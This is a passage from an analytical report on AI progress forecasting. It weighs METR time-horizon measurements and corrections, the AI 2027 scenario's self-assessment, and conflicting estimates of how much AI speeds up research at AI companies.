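| No failures on tasks under 15 minutes | 9 hours | 17 | 30 |
| Corrected for errors in task length | 7.6 hours | 18 | 31 |
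| Only tasks that METR keeps private | 7.2 hours | 18 | 32 |
| Private tasks only, with the correction | 5.3 hours | 20 | 35 |

Halving the starting horizon delays the forecast date by one doubling time, which is four or seven months in this table, while lengthening the doubling time from four months to seven delays it by 12 to 15 months. The date therefore depends more on the horizon's growth rate than on its starting level. The growth rate is also uncertain. METR has few recorded human times for its longest tasks, so a systematic error in their estimated lengths could exaggerate or hide an acceleration in 2025.

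Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another distortion by re-analysing METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. He let the relationship between how long a task takes humans and how hard it is for AI curve, instead of assuming a straight line on a logarithmic scale. Between 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the recent rapid growth in time horizons may reflect AI passing through this easier range. Beyond 30 minutes the relationship was close to a straight line, which gives no support to the AI Futures Project's expectation that each doubling gets easier, at least for tasks of the length METR can test.

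The 50% and 80% horizons can also grow at different rates. In METR's data as reported by Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026), the 50% horizon rose about 2.4-fold, from 4.9 hours for Claude Opus 4.5 to 12 hours for Opus 4.6, while the 80% horizon rose only from 49 minutes to 70. The AI Futures Model uses the 80% horizon, and many of the corrections that lower the 50% figure raise the 80% figure.

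Evidence from outside this suite also suggests that progress has sped up. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted several kinds of curve, including straight lines and accelerating ones, to four measures of ability and tested how well each curve predicted data not used in the fit. It found strong evidence of acceleration on three of the measures. A forecast of how long a task AI can do without writing out its reasoning also proved too low. The forecast, based on data up to April 2026, was that this time horizon would pass 7 minutes by 2028 and reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* puts the horizon of Astra, released in September 2026, between 8 minutes and an hour.

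METR's task suite is now nearing the limit of what it can measure. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published in November, is an update with much longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities were still growing exponentially, but AI did worse at work that needs judgement. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful.

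### Benchmark tasks and a company's own work

The kind of task matters more than any correction to the curve. Greenblatt had expected 50% time horizons to be four times longer on software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas than on METR's suite, but he estimated that they were about 20 times longer. On such tasks, an agent can write its own tests and keep fixing its mistakes until the tests pass.

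AI systems' horizons are shorter on ordinary work inside AI companies than METR's benchmark suggests. Naam estimated 80% horizons of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. Horizons extrapolated from METR's benchmark are 41 and 33 times longer, respectively. Part of the difference comes from how METR times people, because its testers are skilled but new to each problem, and specialists may work up to ten times faster. Greenblatt thought horizons on internal tasks were only two or three times shorter than on METR's suite and that the gap was not growing quickly, while Naam thinks it is widening every month.

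Horizons on easily checked software and on real company work may thus differ several hundredfold, although Greenblatt compared 50% horizons and Naam compared 80% horizons. A gap that size is eight or nine doublings, which would take about three years at four months each. A forecaster could therefore predict METR's next measurement exactly and still be wrong by years about when an Automated Coder will arrive.

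### How AI 2027 has fared

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project graded its *AI 2027* scenario and found that the world was moving at roughly 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace, depending on which measures it included and how it combined them. The project judged its account of early 2026, which centred on the automation of coding, to be accurate. It had expected the best Chinese models to be about six months behind, and an analysis based on the Epoch Capabilities Index put the gap at about four months. Its account of mid-2026 was less accurate because China had not consolidated its AI projects under the state. The largest numerical error was in the forecast of public attention to AI.

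The grade is a useful summary but a loose test, because the group graded itself, chose the measures, and left the predictions about benchmarks in mid-2025 and computing in late 2025 out of the new evaluation. Uplift lagged furthest behind the scenario, partly because the group had since lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. That revision makes the later pace look slower even if nothing else changes.

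Three months later, views had changed, mostly because of new evidence on uplift. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi interpreted METR's investigation of Anthropic as evidence that the world was several months ahead of the scenario. According to Mother Jones, Kokotajlo said the intelligence explosion seemed to be coming in 2027 "after all".

### Measuring uplift

Estimates of how much AI speeds up researchers and engineers differ more than tenfold:

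| Evidence | Uplift |
|---|---|
| METR's study of developers, which it considers too low | 1.04 to 1.2 |
| OpenAI researchers' valuation of coding agents, October 2026 | about 1.7 (implied) |
| Greenblatt's estimate for AI research work | 1.7 |
| Kwa's inference from code merged at Anthropic, second quarter of 2026 | more than 2 |
| Anthropic's staff survey, April 2026 | 4 |
| Anthropic staff using its best internal model, autumn 2026 | about 12 |

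OpenAI asked its researchers what they would give up to keep their coding agents for three months, and the median answer was 40% of their team's headcount. If 60% of a team with agents is worth as much as the whole team without them, agents multiply each person's output by 1/0.6, or about 1.7. Kwa (2026) started from Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they did from 2021 to 2024. Coding is only part of research, so the uplift is smaller than eight, but every standard economic model he tried gave an uplift of more than two. He had to assume that the new code was as good and as concise as the old, and some of his colleagues at METR disagree with him.

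Surveys are the weakest of these sources. METR (2026) warns that people struggle to answer complex quantitative questions accurately, and its own survey measures gains in speed and value separately because the two can differ. In a review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) concluded that the company's staff survey was poor evidence about risk, citing its sample size, wording and coarse questions. The figure of 12 comes from informal Slack polls and interviews, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026), and is double what staff reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

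The forecast depends heavily on which uplift figure is used. In Kokotajlo's simple calculation, with a target of 20 and a doubling time of five months, an uplift of 1.7 in October 2026 puts the Automated Coder in October 2028, while an uplift of 12 puts it in February 2027.

METR's investigation tracked Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index instead of asking people to estimate their own speed. Scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8, The Indian Express reports. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change. This is hard to explain with models in which compute drives all progress. The Direct Approach and Whitfill and colleagues' model have no term for AI's help with research, so neither could have predicted the speed-up.

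Models with such a term correctly predicted a speed-up, but too small a one. According to Zvi, Greenblatt had expected a 1.15- to 1.3-fold speed-up this year. Kwa's middle values imply that AI could do about 56% of research work by November 2026, which would speed up software research only 1.2-fold. Even if AI began the year doing half the work and its share rose as fast as he thought plausible, the speed-up would be 1.4-fold. The AI Futures Project interprets METR's result as a 1.7-fold speed-up in progress as a whole.

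The 12-fold gain that Anthropic's staff reported is also the gain needed to reach 1.7 in Kwa's model. The match may be a coincidence, since both numbers are unreliable. Still, a huge reported gain for individuals is compatible with a modest one for the company, because computing power still limits how many experiments the staff can run.

METR's estimate is open to dispute. Zvi notes that the public models alone show little change apart from a jump at Mythos, so the case depends on unreleased models. Naam points out that Anthropic spent part of the period catching up with its rivals, and cites economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that rising spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. METR's own *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted had several plausible interpretations.

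### Which way the errors run

In January 2026, Epoch AI reviewed forecasts for 2025 and found them mostly right about benchmarks and mixed about real-world effects. Compute-based models have a similar weakness. Their predictions of AI's performance on tests, or of the pace of research inside a company, have usually been too slow, including Cotra's forecast of algorithmic progress, METR's first time-horizon trend and Kwa's estimate of automation. Their predictions of effects outside AI companies have been too fast, most obviously in GATE, whose planner invests far more than anyone actually invests. As of August, *AI 2027* had predicted faster progress than occurred on most of its measures, but it was closest on coding.

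The record therefore favours models of automated AI research in which algorithms improve severalfold a year and AI helps with research before it can do all of it. The record is much weaker evidence about when transformative AI will arrive. Cotra's report and the Direct Approach contain almost no testable predictions about existing systems, so the absence of transformative AI so far can rule out only their lowest compute requirements.

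Two other forecasts will soon face clearer tests. In GATE's default run, the world economy grows 23% in 2027. Whitfill and colleagues' forecast departs from the past trend in AI time horizons only when compute growth slows, which they expect around 2028. If time horizons keep doubling at the same rate after compute growth slows, compute matters less than they assumed.
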